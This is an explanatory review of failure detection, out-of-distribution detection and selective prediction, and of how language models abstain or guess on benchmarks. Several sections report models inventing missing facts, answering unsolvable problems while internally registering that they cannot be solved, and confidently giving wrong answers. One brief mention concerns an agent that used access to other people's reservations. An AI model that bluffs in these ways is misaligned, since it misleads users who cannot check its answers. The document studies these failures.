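A detector that always raises an alarm scores well here because more than half of the runs failed. Failures are common in many such tests. The three policies in *FailureSpot* (2026) failed in 19, 39 and 46 percent of their runs. At those rates, if a detector caught 95 percent of failures and raised false alarms on 5 percent of successes, 81 to 94 percent of its alarms would be correct. If a robot failed only once in 1,000 runs, about 2 percent of the same detector's alarms would be correct. A more reliable robot therefore needs a more accurate detector for halting to be worthwhile.

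### What a detector cannot learn

Better methods may fix some of these failures, but there is also a mathematical limit. In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) asked when a detector trained only on familiar inputs can approach the best possible error rate as its training data grows. They proved that no single learning method can do this for every possible combination of familiar and unfamiliar distributions and any share of unfamiliar inputs.

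Unfamiliar inputs are hard to detect when they overlap with familiar ones. Suppose familiar inputs are numbers spread evenly from 0 to 2 and unfamiliar ones are spread evenly from 1 to 3. A value of 1.5 could be either. If 1 percent of inputs are unfamiliar, the best rule accepts it, but if 90 percent are, the best rule rejects it. The training data contain only familiar inputs and would look the same in both cases, so no method can learn from them which rule to use.

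Fang and colleagues proved that learning to detect unfamiliar inputs can be impossible even when they never overlap with familiar ones. If the training examples are 0.1, 0.4 and 0.9, then 0.6 may be a familiar kind of input that hasn't come up yet, or an unfamiliar one. More examples fill some gaps, but the two kinds may alternate so finely that the detector can always make mistakes in the gaps that remain. The theorem applies when there are infinitely many possible inputs and the detector can represent only a limited range of rules.

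The results rule out any single method that is guaranteed to detect every kind of unfamiliar input. Fang and colleagues conclude that "we should not expect a universally working OOD detection algorithm", where OOD means out-of-distribution. But they identify conditions under which detection can be learned, and they say it can succeed for images whose content and style differ clearly from the training data.

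In *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) proved that a lack of overlap between familiar and unfamiliar inputs is not enough to make detection learnable, even if the detector may use any rule and the amount of data it needs may vary from case to case. However, detection becomes learnable if every unfamiliar input is more than some known distance from every familiar one. If that distance is 0.5, anything within 0.5 of a training example must be familiar, and the detector can flag everything else. This detector never misses an unfamiliar input, and its false alarm rate falls toward zero as training examples accumulate.

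Whether the assumption holds depends on how distance is measured. The network trained on airplanes, cats and trucks mapped cats and dogs to nearby features, even though they are different animals. The theorem helps an engineer who has reason to expect a gap, and that reason has to come from knowledge of the task.

### Whether "unfamiliar" applies to general models

All these detectors compare an input with a reference distribution. An engineer who trained a classifier on ImageNet can name that reference, though the comparison still involves choices. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues, 2021) cites a 1969 definition of outliers as samples that "appear to deviate markedly" from the others, and points out that someone must choose how to measure the deviation and how much counts as marked. For example, two pictures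 may be close in pixel values but far apart in a network's features.

A model trained on much of the internet has no clear reference for judging whether an input is unfamiliar. Its training data contain medical notes, jokes, computer code and misspelled questions about almost everything, so nobody can say exactly what they cover. One can argue that the idea of an out-of-distribution input therefore no longer applies to general systems. Hardly anything is completely new to such a model, and when something is, users usually want the model to handle it. A hospital that buys a new scanner would rather have a model that reads the new images correctly than one that flags the change of scanner.

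Li and colleagues' experiments support part of this argument. They treat detecting a change and handling it well as different goals that can conflict. When they trained a CIFAR-10 network to be unsure about a collection of unrelated pictures, it became better at detecting most kinds of new class, but its accuracy on altered pictures of its own ten classes fell by more than 10 percent. This is also some evidence for the premise that wider generalization means fewer halts, since a network that treats a blurred horse like a sharp one leaves less of a difference for a detector to find.

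Tests of larger models suggest that broad training does not remove the difference between inputs that belong to a task and inputs that don't. The largest model tested had learned from internet-scale data, yet its features did not fully separate ImageNet's classes from others. Even a simple classifier trained on examples of both had an AUROC more than 5 points below perfect.

Familiar parts can also form unfamiliar combinations. Cluttered tables and reworded instructions are ordinary, but they cause broadly trained policies to fail. Rajaprakash and colleagues began with a version of π0 already trained for their type of robot setup, but it completed no tasks in preliminary tests, so they had to train it further on 20 demonstrations.

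A request can be worded in a familiar way but involve new tools or stakes. In the gym incident, a detector that examined only the user's request would probably not have raised an alarm, because the danger came from the agent's access to other people's reservations. Similarly, a command to delete a database may be identical whether it refers to a test copy or a company's only copy.

The reply is stronger if OOD means that past performance gives no basis for estimating how often the system will be right. A case is then familiar only if someone has measured the system on the same job, with the same tools and as much at stake. Engineers can often check the permissions and the possible loss directly, without computing a score from the text. But people use general-purpose agents largely for jobs nobody has tested them on. This kind of check would correctly call most of those jobs unfamiliar, and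 an agent that halted at each one would be of little use.

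## Selective prediction: declining to answer at a known error rate

In selective prediction, a system declines to answer when its answer is likely to be wrong, whether or not the input is familiar. Its designers want it to answer as often as possible while keeping its error rate below a level they chose in advance.

### Coverage, selective risk and Chow's rule

A selective predictor is a pair (f, g). The predictor f produces an answer for every input x, and the selection rule g decides whether to release it. If g(x) = 1, the system outputs f(x), and if g(x) = 0, it outputs "don't know". Usually g compares a confidence score with a threshold. Two numbers describe the result:

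coverage = E[g(x)]

selective risk = E[loss(x) · g(x)] / E[g(x)]

E means the average over all inputs, and the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. Coverage is therefore the share of inputs the system answers, and selective risk is the error rate among those answers. A system that answers 80 of 100 inputs and gets 4 of them wrong has 80 percent coverage and 5 percent selective risk.

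The best threshold depends on how much worse an error is than an abstention. As Doku (2026) recounts in *The Confidence Gate Theorem*, C. K. Chow worked out the best rule for given costs in 1970. It follows in three steps:

1. Suppose a wrong answer costs 1, abstaining costs d, and a right answer costs nothing.
2. If the system's best answer has a probability p of being right, answering costs 1 − p on average.
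3. Answering is at least as good as abstaining when 1 − p ≤ d, which means p ≥ 1 − d.

If declining to answer is a tenth as bad as answering wrongly, the system should answer only when it has at least a 90 percent chance of being right.

The same reasoning applies when a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 4, and abstaining earns nothing. Answering earns p − 4(1 − p) = 5p − 4 points on average, which is at least zero when p ≥ 0.8. In Chow's terms, a wrong answer is 5 points worse than a right one and abstaining is 1 point worse, so d = 1/5. Kang and colleagues used these rewards to train their image classifier to abstain.

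Chow's rule requires the true probability of being right. In *Leveraging Data to Say No*, Sarkar, Li and colleagues (2026) note that a classifier's highest class probability is the best possible score if its probabilities are calibrated, but that this breaks down for tasks such as writing captions. Captions don't come from a fixed list over which probability can be divided, and many different captions may suit the same picture, so a low probability for one wording doesn't mean the caption is wrong.

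The rule also requires someone to state how bad a wrong answer is compared with declining to answer. In *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017) point out that this would be hard to specify for an autopilot that can hand control back to the driver. They instead let the user choose an acceptable error rate and look for the highest coverage that stays within it.

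### A risk-coverage table

Suppose a classifier makes ten predictions and seven are right. The table sorts them by confidence. In each row, the threshold is just low enough to allow one more answer than in the row before. The last column shows what the selective risk would be if all seven right answers ranked above the three wrong ones.

| Confidence | Right? | Coverage | Selective risk | Selective risk with perfect ranking |
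|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | Yes | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.97 | Yes | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.95 | Yes | 30% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.91 | No | 40% | 25% | 0% |
| 0.88 | Yes | 50% | 20% | 0% |
| 0.84 | Yes | 60% | 17% | 0% |
| 0.75 | Yes | 70% | 14% | 0% |
| 0.66 | No | 80% | 25% | 12.5% |
| 0.58 | Yes | 90% | 22% | 22% |
| 0.41 | No | 100% | 30% | 30% |

With a threshold of 0.8, the classifier answers six inputs and gets five right. Under the points scheme it scores 5 − 4 = 1, while answering all ten would score 7 − 12 = −5.

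Raising the confidence threshold can increase the error rate among the answers given. Raising it from 0.75 to 0.91 increases the selective risk from 14 to 25 percent, because it discards three right answers and keeps a wrong one. The discarded answers fall in what Doku calls an inversion zone, a band of confidence in which predictions are more accurate than those above it. He proved that raising the threshold never lowers accuracy if and only if there are no such zones.

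### How held-out data yield a guarantee

A threshold that worked well on past examples may simply have been lucky. Geifman and El-Yaniv allow for luck with the following procedure:

1. Take a trained network and m labeled examples that it did not train on. Choose a target error rate and a small probability δ that the guarantee may fail.
2. Sort the examples by confidence and pick a threshold. Count the examples above it and the errors among them.
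3. Calculate the highest true error rate that is still plausible. This is the rate at which the chance of seeing so few errors has dropped to δ/k, where k is the number of thresholds the procedure will try.
4. If that rate is below the target, try a lower threshold, so that the system answers more often. Otherwise try a higher one. The search halves the remaining range each time, so k is only log₂ m, rounded up.

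For example, let m be 5,000 and δ be 0.001. The procedure tries 13 thresholds, so the allowed chance of failure for each is 0.001/13, or about 0.00008. Suppose 1,000 examples lie above one threshold and the network got all of them right. If its true error rate were 1 percent, the chance of getting all 1,000 right would be 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.00004. This is below the allowed 0.00008, so the procedure can rule out an error rate of 1 percent or more.

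Geifman and El-Yaniv tested the procedure with δ = 0.001. Their CIFAR-10 network had an error rate of about 6.5 percent when it answered everything. With a target error rate of 1 percent, it answered 79 percent of new pictures and got 0.9 percent of those wrong. Meeting a target required declining far more pictures on ImageNet, which has many more classes. Their better network answered 65 percent of the pictures with a target of 10 percent, 49 percent with a target of 5 percent, and 26 percent with a target of 2 percent.

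The guarantee covers only the average over all answers, so the obstacle detector that misses every wheelchair user could still meet its target.

The guarantee also depends on the held-out examples coming from the same distribution as the inputs in use. The calculation in the third step treats both as tosses of the same coin, with the same chance of error. If the inputs change, that chance may change too, and 1,000 successes on the old inputs put no limit on the error rate on the new ones. Suppose the system is wrong on 1 percent of familiar inputs, and a tenth of its answers now concern a new kind of input on which it is wrong 40 percent of the time. The overall error rate is then 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 40 = 4.9 percent, nearly five times the guaranteed limit. The system might still answer about as often as before, so its users would have no sign of the change.

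### Answering questions from unfamiliar sources

In *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift*, Kamath, Jia and Liang (2020) measured how much coverage a model loses after such a change. They trained a language model on SQuAD, a collection of questions about Wikipedia passages where each answer is an excerpt from the passage. They tested it on equal numbers of new SQuAD questions and questions from another collection, such as one based on news articles or one whose questions require combining several facts. The model got 81 percent of the SQuAD questions right, but only 18 to 48 percent of those in the five other collections.

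Declining every unfamiliar question would have thrown away many right answers. But a single confidence threshold also worked badly, because the model's accuracy at a given confidence differed between SQuAD questions and unfamiliar ones. At a confidence of 0.6, it was right about 80 percent of the time on SQuAD questions and about 45 percent of the time on unfamiliar ones. Any threshold low enough to release most of the right SQuAD answers also released many wrong answers.

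The researchers then trained a second, small model, which they call a calibrator, to predict whether the first model's answer was right. It used the length of the passage, the length of the answer and the five highest probabilities. Its training examples came from SQuAD and from one unfamiliar collection, but never the one used in the test. Averaged over all pairs of collections, these were the highest coverages at which 80 percent of the released answers were right:

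| Selection rule | Coverage at 80% accuracy |
|---|---|
| The model's own confidence | 48% |
| Calibrator trained on SQuAD only | 54% |
| Calibrator trained on SQuAD and another unfamiliar collection | 56% |
| Perfect ranking of the same answers | 75% |

The confidence threshold lost coverage compared with a perfect ranking, and the calibrator recovered less than a third of that loss. This supports the premise that abstention added afterwards restores only part of what was lost, at least for this small model. The figures are also somewhat optimistic, because the thresholds were set to give 80 percent on the test questions, whereas a designer has to choose a threshold without knowing the answers.

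Experience with one unfamiliar source helped most when the next source resembled it. Two collections used passages from web searches, and experience with either one helped with the other. No other collection helped much with the questions that required combining facts. In a separate test, Kamath and colleagues trained the model on questions whose passage contained no answer. This hardly improved its selective predictions, because a model can learn to recognize that a passage lacks the answer without learning when it is about to make a mistake.

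They contrast their model with early programmed systems that had a "natural ability to abstain". SHRDLU, from 1972, recognized sentences it couldn't parse or found ambiguous. QUALM, from 1977, answered questions about stories by building a chain of reasoning, and declined to answer if it found no supporting chain. Unlike the expert system that would diagnose a car with measles, these programs had to interpret the whole input before they could answer, so they often gave no answer when an input fell outside their rules.

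Doku found that some confidence scores become useless when the world changes. In one experiment with film ratings, he tested the system on later ratings it had not seen. A natural confidence score is the number of ratings the system has already seen, but older ratings may reflect tastes that people no longer have. As he raised the threshold on this score, accuracy fell on three occasions, the same number as when the system abstained at random. With scores that accounted for how recent the ratings were, or how much several models disagreed, accuracy fell only once or twice.

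### What separates real selective classifiers from ideal ones

In the table of ten predictions, a perfect ranking would allow 70 percent coverage without any errors, but the actual ranking gives a selective risk of 14 percent there. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, call this difference the selective-classification gap. For a classifier with an overall accuracy of a, the ideal accuracy is 100 percent up to a coverage of a. Beyond that, it is a divided by the coverage. They proved that five sources of error together limit how large the gap can be:

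- Some inputs are ambiguous, so even the best possible classifier will get some of them wrong.
- The model may be too simple to represent the best rule.
- The confidence scores may rank wrong answers above right ones.
- A limited number of examples makes the measurements imprecise.
- Training may be imperfect, or the inputs may have changed since training.

Many common corrections to confidence don't change the ranking, so they don't help separate the classifier's right answers from its wrong ones. Suppose an engineer finds that the classifier in the table is overconfident and multiplies every score by 0.9. The scores may now be closer to the true probabilities, but their order is the same, so the selective risk at each level of coverage is the same too. The correction still helps someone who uses Chow's rule, since a threshold of 0.8 is right only if a score of 0.8 means an 80 percent chance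 of being correct.

Temperature scaling can slightly change how answers rank by confidence, since its effect on the highest probability depends on all the other scores. In tests on CIFAR-100, Rabanser and Papernot found that it improved calibration but left the gap almost unchanged. Combining five separately trained networks narrowed the gap most, because averaging their outputs can move an answer up or down the ranking. The calibrator for SQuAD could also reorder answers, since it used the passage's length.

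The gap between a classifier's accuracy at a given coverage and the ideal widened when the inputs changed. Rabanser and Papernot found this when they distorted CIFAR-10 pictures with increasing severity, and when they tested a cancer detector on tissue images from a hospital that had supplied none of the training data. The ideal is lower for a less accurate classifier, so lower accuracy alone doesn't explain the wider gap. The classifiers also got worse at ranking their answers by how likely they were to be correct.

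### Answering only when all surviving rules agree

Some guarantees hold even if an adversary chooses the inputs. Li, Littman and Walsh (2008), in *Knows What It Knows*, describe a learner that may say "I don't know" but may never give a wrong answer. The learner starts with a list of hypotheses, which are candidate rules for producing the right answer, and one of them has to be true. It then handles each input as follows:

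1. Work out what every remaining hypothesis predicts.
2. If they all agree, give that answer.
3. If they disagree, say "I don't know" and find out the right answer.
4. Cross off every hypothesis that predicted something else.

The learner answers only when all the remaining hypotheses agree, and its answers are always right because the true hypothesis never leaves the list. It says "I don't know" only when at least two hypotheses disagree. They can't both be right, so at least one leaves the list. A list of N hypotheses can lose at most N − 1 before only the true one remains, so the learner says "I don't know" at most N − 1 times.

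In the paper's example, a bar owner wants to predict fights. One regular, the instigator, starts a fight whenever he is present, unless another regular, the peacemaker, is there too. With three regulars, Ann, Bob and Cal, there are six possible pairs of instigator and peacemaker. If all three come on the first evening, the owner can predict that there will be no fight, since the peacemaker must be among them. If only Ann and Bob come, the six hypotheses give different predictions, so the owner admits ignorance and waits to see what happens. If a fight breaks out, either Ann or Bob is the instigator and Cal is the peacemaker, which leaves two hypotheses. If Ann then comes alone, those two give different predictions, so the owner has to wait again, and a quiet evening shows that Bob is the instigator. The owner has admitted ignorance twice, out of a possible five times, and can now predict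 every evening correctly.

The owner's prediction for the first evening was about a group that had never met before. A detector of unfamiliar inputs would have flagged it, but every possibility the owner still considered led to the same answer. Checking for this agreement suits general systems better than checking for unfamiliarity, because it lets a system answer new questions whenever the information it has is enough to determine the answer.

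The main drawback of this method is the assumptions it requires. If the true rule isn't on the learner's list of hypotheses, the learner can be wrong even when all the remaining hypotheses agree. Suppose Ann and Bob both start fights. After a fight when they come together and another when Ann comes alone, the only hypothesis left is that Ann is the instigator and Cal the peacemaker. The owner then wrongly predicts a quiet evening when Bob comes alone. The simple procedure also requires observations without noise, since a single mistaken report could rule out the true hypothesis. And someone has to supply the right answer after every "I don't know", much as a mentor might help an agent that asks.

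The list can also be impractically long. *The Utility of Abstaining in Binary Classification* (2015) notes that storing every surviving hypothesis can require exponential memory. For a modern neural network, the list would contain every parameter setting that fits the data, and on many inputs some of those settings would disagree.

Even with unlimited memory, a learner that must never be wrong may have to abstain for a very long time. Suppose the answer is yes when every switch in some unknown subset of n switches is on, and no otherwise. A learner that is allowed to guess can answer "no" when unsure and will make at most n + 1 mistakes. A learner that must never be wrong can need on the order of 2^(n/2) abstentions. With 40 switches, that is about a million abstentions, compared with at most 41 mistakes. *Online Learning with Abstention* (2017) describes this kind of learning as the special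 case in which the penalty is infinite for an error but finite for an abstention. In Chow's rule, d then shrinks to zero relative to the penalty for an error, and the threshold rises to certainty.

### Guarantees for arbitrary test inputs

A designer who can tolerate a few errors may need far fewer abstentions. *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) proved a guarantee of this kind for a learner that receives labeled examples from one distribution and then classifies a batch of inputs from any source, including an adversary. The learner can inspect the whole unlabeled batch before it decides where to abstain.

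Suppose a chemical reaction works only within a single continuous range of temperatures, but the limits of that range are unknown. The reaction worked at 30 and 50 degrees and failed at 20 and 60. It must then also work between 30 and 50 and fail below 20 and above 60, so a learner can avoid all errors by abstaining only between 20 and 30 and between 50 and 60.

Now suppose all of 10,000 past trials failed. The working range, if there is one, could lie in any of the narrow gaps between neighboring failures. A learner that must never be wrong would therefore have to abstain on almost every new temperature. A learner that can tolerate 20 errors can instead count how many inputs in the batch fall into each gap. It abstains in gaps that contain more than 20 inputs and answers "fails" everywhere else. The working range fits inside one gap, so the learner makes at most 20 errors. Inputs like the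 past trials will be thinly spread, so the learner will answer most of them. If an adversary finds the working range and sends thousands of inputs there, that gap will contain more than 20 inputs and the learner will abstain on them.

Their general algorithm, Rejectron, works in a similar way:

1. Train a classifier h on the labeled examples.
2. Search for another classifier that agrees with h on every training example but disagrees with it on more than a share ε of the batch, counting only inputs not yet rejected.
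3. If there is one, reject all inputs on which the two disagree, and search again.
4. If there is none, stop and use h on the remaining inputs.

The algorithm relies on the same assumption as the bar owner, that the true rule is among the candidates. The true rule agrees with h on the training examples, so if h were wrong on more than a share ε of the batch, the true rule would meet the search criteria and the search would continue. Each round rejects more than a share ε of the batch, so there are at most 1/ε rounds. The algorithm never rejects a training example, so with enough of them it will rarely reject new inputs from the same distribution.

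This guarantee limits abstentions only on familiar inputs, so the algorithm may reject an entire batch that has nothing in common with the training data. The guaranteed error rate is also a share of the whole batch rather than of the answers. A system that abstained on 98 percent of a batch and got the other 2 percent wrong would have an error rate of 2 percent by this measure, but a selective risk of 100 percent.

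It also needs a lot of data. Halving the error takes roughly four times as many examples, compared with roughly twice as many in ordinary learning, and Goldwasser and colleagues proved that no method can avoid this in general. Even for intervals on a line, which are about the simplest thing a machine could learn, the guarantee is modest. With 100,000 labeled examples and a batch of 100,000, their formula guarantees with 99 percent probability at most about 9 percent errors on new inputs from the batch's source and 4.5 percent rejections on familiar ones. Actual results may be much better.

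Finally, the right answer for a given input must stay the same, and the whole batch must be available before the system decides. A train can't collect 100,000 camera images before deciding whether to brake. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that rejections can still be useful afterwards, for example if a hospital discovers that a cluster of unusual lung scans was an early sign of a new disease.

They showed why the batch matters using a classifier for eight handwritten lowercase letters. In one test, half the inputs were capitals. SelectiveNet, a network that learns both to predict and to abstain but doesn't use the batch, rejected mostly capitals and had an error rate of 0.8 percent. In another test, an adversary found one misclassified example of each letter and submitted it 3,000 times with tiny changes. SelectiveNet's error rate rose to 77 percent, because each copy looked as acceptable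 as the first. The simplest version of the researchers' method trains a classifier to distinguish the batch from the training data, then rejects inputs that clearly differ from the training data. It kept both errors and unnecessary rejections low in both tests.

If inputs arrive one at a time, a system can adjust its threshold as it goes. Lee, Jung and Park (2025), in *Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback*, do this for language models using only a thumbs-up or thumbs-down from the user. Their algorithm keeps a weight for each of many possible thresholds and picks one at random, favoring those with high weights. After the feedback, it lowers the weight of each threshold that would have led to an abstention or a wrong answer, and lowers it much more for a wrong answer. Feedback on one answer gives information about many thresholds, because if an answer with a score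 of 0.75 was wrong, every threshold up to 0.75 would have released it.

Lee and colleagues proved that the number of wrong answers beyond the allowed share grows no faster than roughly the square root of the number of questions, even if an adversary picks each question after seeing the earlier responses. When the number of questions quadruples, the limit on the excess only doubles, so it shrinks as a share of all questions. The method requires no assumption about where questions come from, but it requires honest feedback, and its guarantee applies only to the running total. Errors can still cluster soon after the questions change, which may be acceptable for trivia but not for an agent whose first error could delete a database.

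## Whether more capable language models abstain less

A selective predictor abstains when its confidence falls below a set threshold. Most people use language models without such a threshold, so the model can abstain only in its text, by writing "I don't know" or asking the user a question. If wider generalization means fewer halts, more capable models should give these replies less often.

More capable models could abstain less just because they can answer more questions, which would be harmless. Suppose one model can answer 30 of 100 questions, and on the other 70 it gives 35 wrong answers and abstains 35 times. A better model can answer 80, and on the other 20 it gives 10 wrong answers and abstains 10 times. The better model abstains much less, but both models abstain on half of the questions they can't answer. The lower abstention rate is worrying only if more capable models also abstain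 on a smaller share of the questions they can't answer.

### Early models that often failed to answer at all

*Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, 2024) compared 32 models from three families: OpenAI's GPT models from GPT-3 to GPT-4, Meta's LLaMA, and BLOOM, which came from an open scientific collaboration. Some were "raw" models, trained only to continue text. Others were trained further, for example to follow instructions or to produce answers that people rated highly.

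The questions covered five tasks: adding numbers of up to 100 digits, solving anagrams, naming the largest city within a given distance of another, answering science questions, and transforming information, such as rescheduling a conference. The researchers asked each question in 15 wordings and sorted about 4.2 million responses into correct, incorrect and avoidant.

Larger models and models with further training gave more correct answers. But avoidance fell sharply and almost disappeared in GPT-4, and wrong answers replaced much of it. The LLaMA family showed a smaller change in the same direction. Even without further training, larger models trained with more computing power gave considerably more wrong answers as well as more correct ones.

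These results seem to support the premise, but Zhou and colleagues counted any response that wasn't an answer as avoidance, including refusals, statements of ignorance, and text that didn't address the question. Much of the raw models' avoidance was of this last kind. A model that continues an addition problem with a second addition problem has not detected that the first was too hard, so it is more like a frozen laptop than a fail-stop processor, which halts when it detects a fault.

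When later models avoided a question, they more often said that they didn't know the answer. Zhou and colleagues call this a positive trend, although it was inconsistent and too small to make up for the overall drop in avoidance. The few deliberate halts the models gained replaced only some of the many accidental ones they lost. Even an accidental halt has some value to users, because they can see that a model hasn't answered an addition problem if it replies with another one.

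Deliberate abstention would be most useful on hard questions, but as difficulty rose, avoidance rarely increased as fast as wrong answers did. GPT-4 improved on its predecessor mainly on questions of medium or high difficulty, and it still failed some very simple ones. This makes errors harder to anticipate, because someone who has seen a model add two 50-digit numbers has little reason to check its answer to 3,913 plus 92.

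The researchers also tested whether people would notice the errors. Participants, mostly non-experts recruited online, judged each model output correct, incorrect or avoidant, or said they were unsure. They often accepted wrong answers as correct. The researchers found few ranges of difficulty in which this happened rarely enough for human checking to be a reliable safeguard. The main exceptions were easy additions and a wider range of anagrams, which take much less effort to check than to solve. Participants could tell when questions were hard but still frequently accepted wrong answers to them.

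This directly supports the argument's conclusion that errors become less visible, though specialists checking answers in their own field might do better. The study is now dated, since its newest model is from 2023, and it left out models that use external tools or extended reasoning.

### Questions that have no answer

Zhou and colleagues' questions all had correct answers. In *AbstentionBench*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tested what models do when a question can't be answered as it stands. In one example, a vet has prescribed a dog 5 milligrams of a drug per kilogram, and the owner asks how much to give but doesn't state the dog's weight.

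The benchmark combines 20 datasets with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. Some are about things nobody knows or events after the model's training. Others rest on a false assumption, depend on personal opinion, leave out a necessary fact, or don't make clear what the user wants. The benchmark measures the share of these questions on which a model abstains. Any reply that avoids a definite answer counts as an abstention, including one that expresses uncertainty or points out what is missing. Another language model classified the replies, and its labels matched human labels on 88 percent of a sample.

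Results for the 20 models varied widely between datasets, from nearly perfect on a set of questions with unknown answers to nearly zero on a medical one. Size made almost no difference. Versions of Llama with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters abstained about equally often on average.

Reasoning training affected abstention more than model size did. A reasoning model writes out a long chain of working before it answers, and developers often make one by training an existing model further. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two such models with the models they were made from and found that abstention fell by 24 percent on average. It fell even on mathematics and science questions, where reasoning models usually excel. One of the two, s1.1, solved more of the solvable problems than the model it was made from, but when a necessary fact was missing, it often invented one. Letting s1.1 reason for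 longer raised its accuracy further, while its abstention stayed the same or fell.

Two pairs of models are a small sample, and OpenAI's o1 gave mixed results when the researchers varied its reasoning effort. Better evidence about the cause comes from Tülu 3, a model whose developers released a copy after each stage of training. In the first two stages, the model learned from example answers and then from comparisons of better and worse answers. Abstention rose on most kinds of question but fell on those that lacked a necessary fact. In the last stage, the developers rewarded the model for answers that a program could verify, and abstention fell. The model's size did not change, so the fall must have come from the training.

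In *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) investigated whether reasoning models fail to recognize unanswerable problems or recognize them and answer anyway. They gave five models with 7 to 14 billion parameters mathematics problems that had no solution, such as a calculation with an undefined operation, and told them to write "I don't know" if information was missing. When the models failed, they either made up the missing information and gave an answer or repeated the same reasoning until they reached the response length limit.

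The researchers then interrupted the models partway through their reasoning and asked for an immediate answer. In more than half the cases where a model had gone in circles, it could correctly answer "I don't know" when interrupted. They also trained a probe, a simple classifier that uses the numbers inside the network, to distinguish solvable from unsolvable problems. By the end of the reasoning, the probe was right more than 80 percent of the time for most models.

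A successful probe doesn't prove that a model uses the information, and the probe may have picked up traces of how the researchers altered the problems. But the interrupted answers suggest that the models could use it. Liu and colleagues also built a method that monitors such a probe and steers the model toward abstaining when the probe indicates an unsolvable problem:

| Model | Abstention on unsolvable problems | Abstention with monitoring | Accuracy on solvable problems | Accuracy with monitoring |
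|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 21% | 74% | 70% | 67% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 37% | 74% | 70% | 68% |
| Qwen3-8B | 47% | 75% | 61% | 62% |
| Qwen3-14B | 54% | 78% | 67% | 65% |

Most of the missing abstentions could therefore be recovered with little loss of accuracy. Even without monitoring, the larger model in each family abstained more often than the smaller one, the opposite of what the premise implies.

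### Right answers and wrong answers in current models

A question may also have an answer that the model doesn't know. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) tests models on 6,000 such questions in fields including law, health and software engineering, with short, exact answers such as a date or a number. Models can't look anything up, and they are told to answer only if they are confident, because abstaining is better than being wrong.

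The test's two main measures are:

index = 100 × (right − wrong) / all questions

hallucination rate = wrong / (wrong + partly right + abstained)

The index runs from −100 to 100 and is zero for a model that gives as many wrong answers as right ones. The hallucination rate covers only questions the model did not get right, so it is the number needed to test the premise. The rate is 50 percent for both models in the example, which could answer 30 and 80 questions.

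Artificial Analysis now runs a revised version with harder questions, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads at its highest setting, with 79 percent accuracy and an index of 67. Out of every 100 questions, it therefore gets 79 right and 12 wrong, and it abstains or is partly right on the other 9. Its hallucination rate is about 57 percent, because it gives wrong answers to 12 of the 21 questions it doesn't get right.

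Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy of any model on the test, but it gives a wrong answer to more than half of the questions it doesn't get right. A user would rarely notice this, because only 12 of its 91 fully right or wrong answers, about 13 percent, are wrong.

Two of Google's Gemini 4 models, Carbon at its medium setting and Argon at its high setting, have the lowest hallucination rate, 4 percent. Because that rate is a share of only the questions a model did not get right, Carbon gave at most about 4 wrong answers per 100 questions. But it also gave fewer right answers than Fable 5.2, which has the three highest index scores, each at a different setting. The lowest of those three scores is 64, and with so few wrong answers Carbon would have scored higher than that if its accuracy had been above about 66 percent.

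Which of the two is more useful depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. The index penalizes a wrong answer as much as it rewards a right one, so by Chow's rule a model should answer whenever its confidence is above 50 percent. That may suit someone who will check every answer anyway, but a pharmacist who can look up a dose would probably prefer a model that leaves more questions unanswered.

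A model doesn't have to be powerful to have a low hallucination rate. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has the third-lowest rate, at 8 percent. But a model can also get a low rate by refusing many questions. A program that abstained on every question would have a hallucination rate of zero and an index of zero, and Jackson and colleagues note that this index would have placed it fourth among the 36 models they tested in 2025. Comparing models with similar accuracy is a better way to find out whether capability itself reduces abstention.

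### Capability or incentives

One of the two main explanations for why models guess is that becoming more capable makes them abstain less. A model that can produce a plausible answer to almost any question seldom has to stop. When s1.1 invents a missing fact to finish a calculation, it uses a skill that a weaker model might lack.

The second explanation is that training and scoring reward guessing. Kalai and colleagues made this argument in 2025, and Jackson and colleagues designed their index in response to it. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or an abstention. A guess with a 10 percent chance of being right therefore earns 0.1 points on average, while abstaining earns nothing. Developers who train a model to score well on such tests teach it to guess even when its answer is unlikely to be right. A large enough penalty for wrong answers would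 instead teach it to abstain in those cases, as it did for Kang and colleagues' image classifier.

If capability were the main cause, models with about the same accuracy should have similar hallucination rates. The following pairs come from the original version of AA-Omniscience:

| Model | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Wrong answers per 100 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high) | 39% | 81% | 49 |
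| Grok 4 | 39% | 64% | 39 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 56% | 88% | 39 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 55% | 50% | 23 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 65% | 64% | 22 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 67% | 73% | 24 |

The two Gemini models provide the clearest comparison because Artificial Analysis measured almost the same accuracy for both. Gemini 3 Pro's hallucination rate was 88 percent at its launch, according to the technology news site The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* later reported that the rate for its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, was 38 points lower. The successor also ranked first on a combined index of ten tests, so it was very capable in other respects. Google had cut wrong answers by about two-fifths without making the model noticeably less knowledgeable.

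Anthropic's newer models, by contrast, abstained less. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Fable 5.1 attempted more questions than its predecessor and got more of them right, but also answered more of the remaining ones wrongly, and these effects canceled out, so the index did not change. Claude Opus 5 also answered more often when uncertain than Opus 4.8 did, and its hallucination rate rose by 14 points to 50 percent, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5*.

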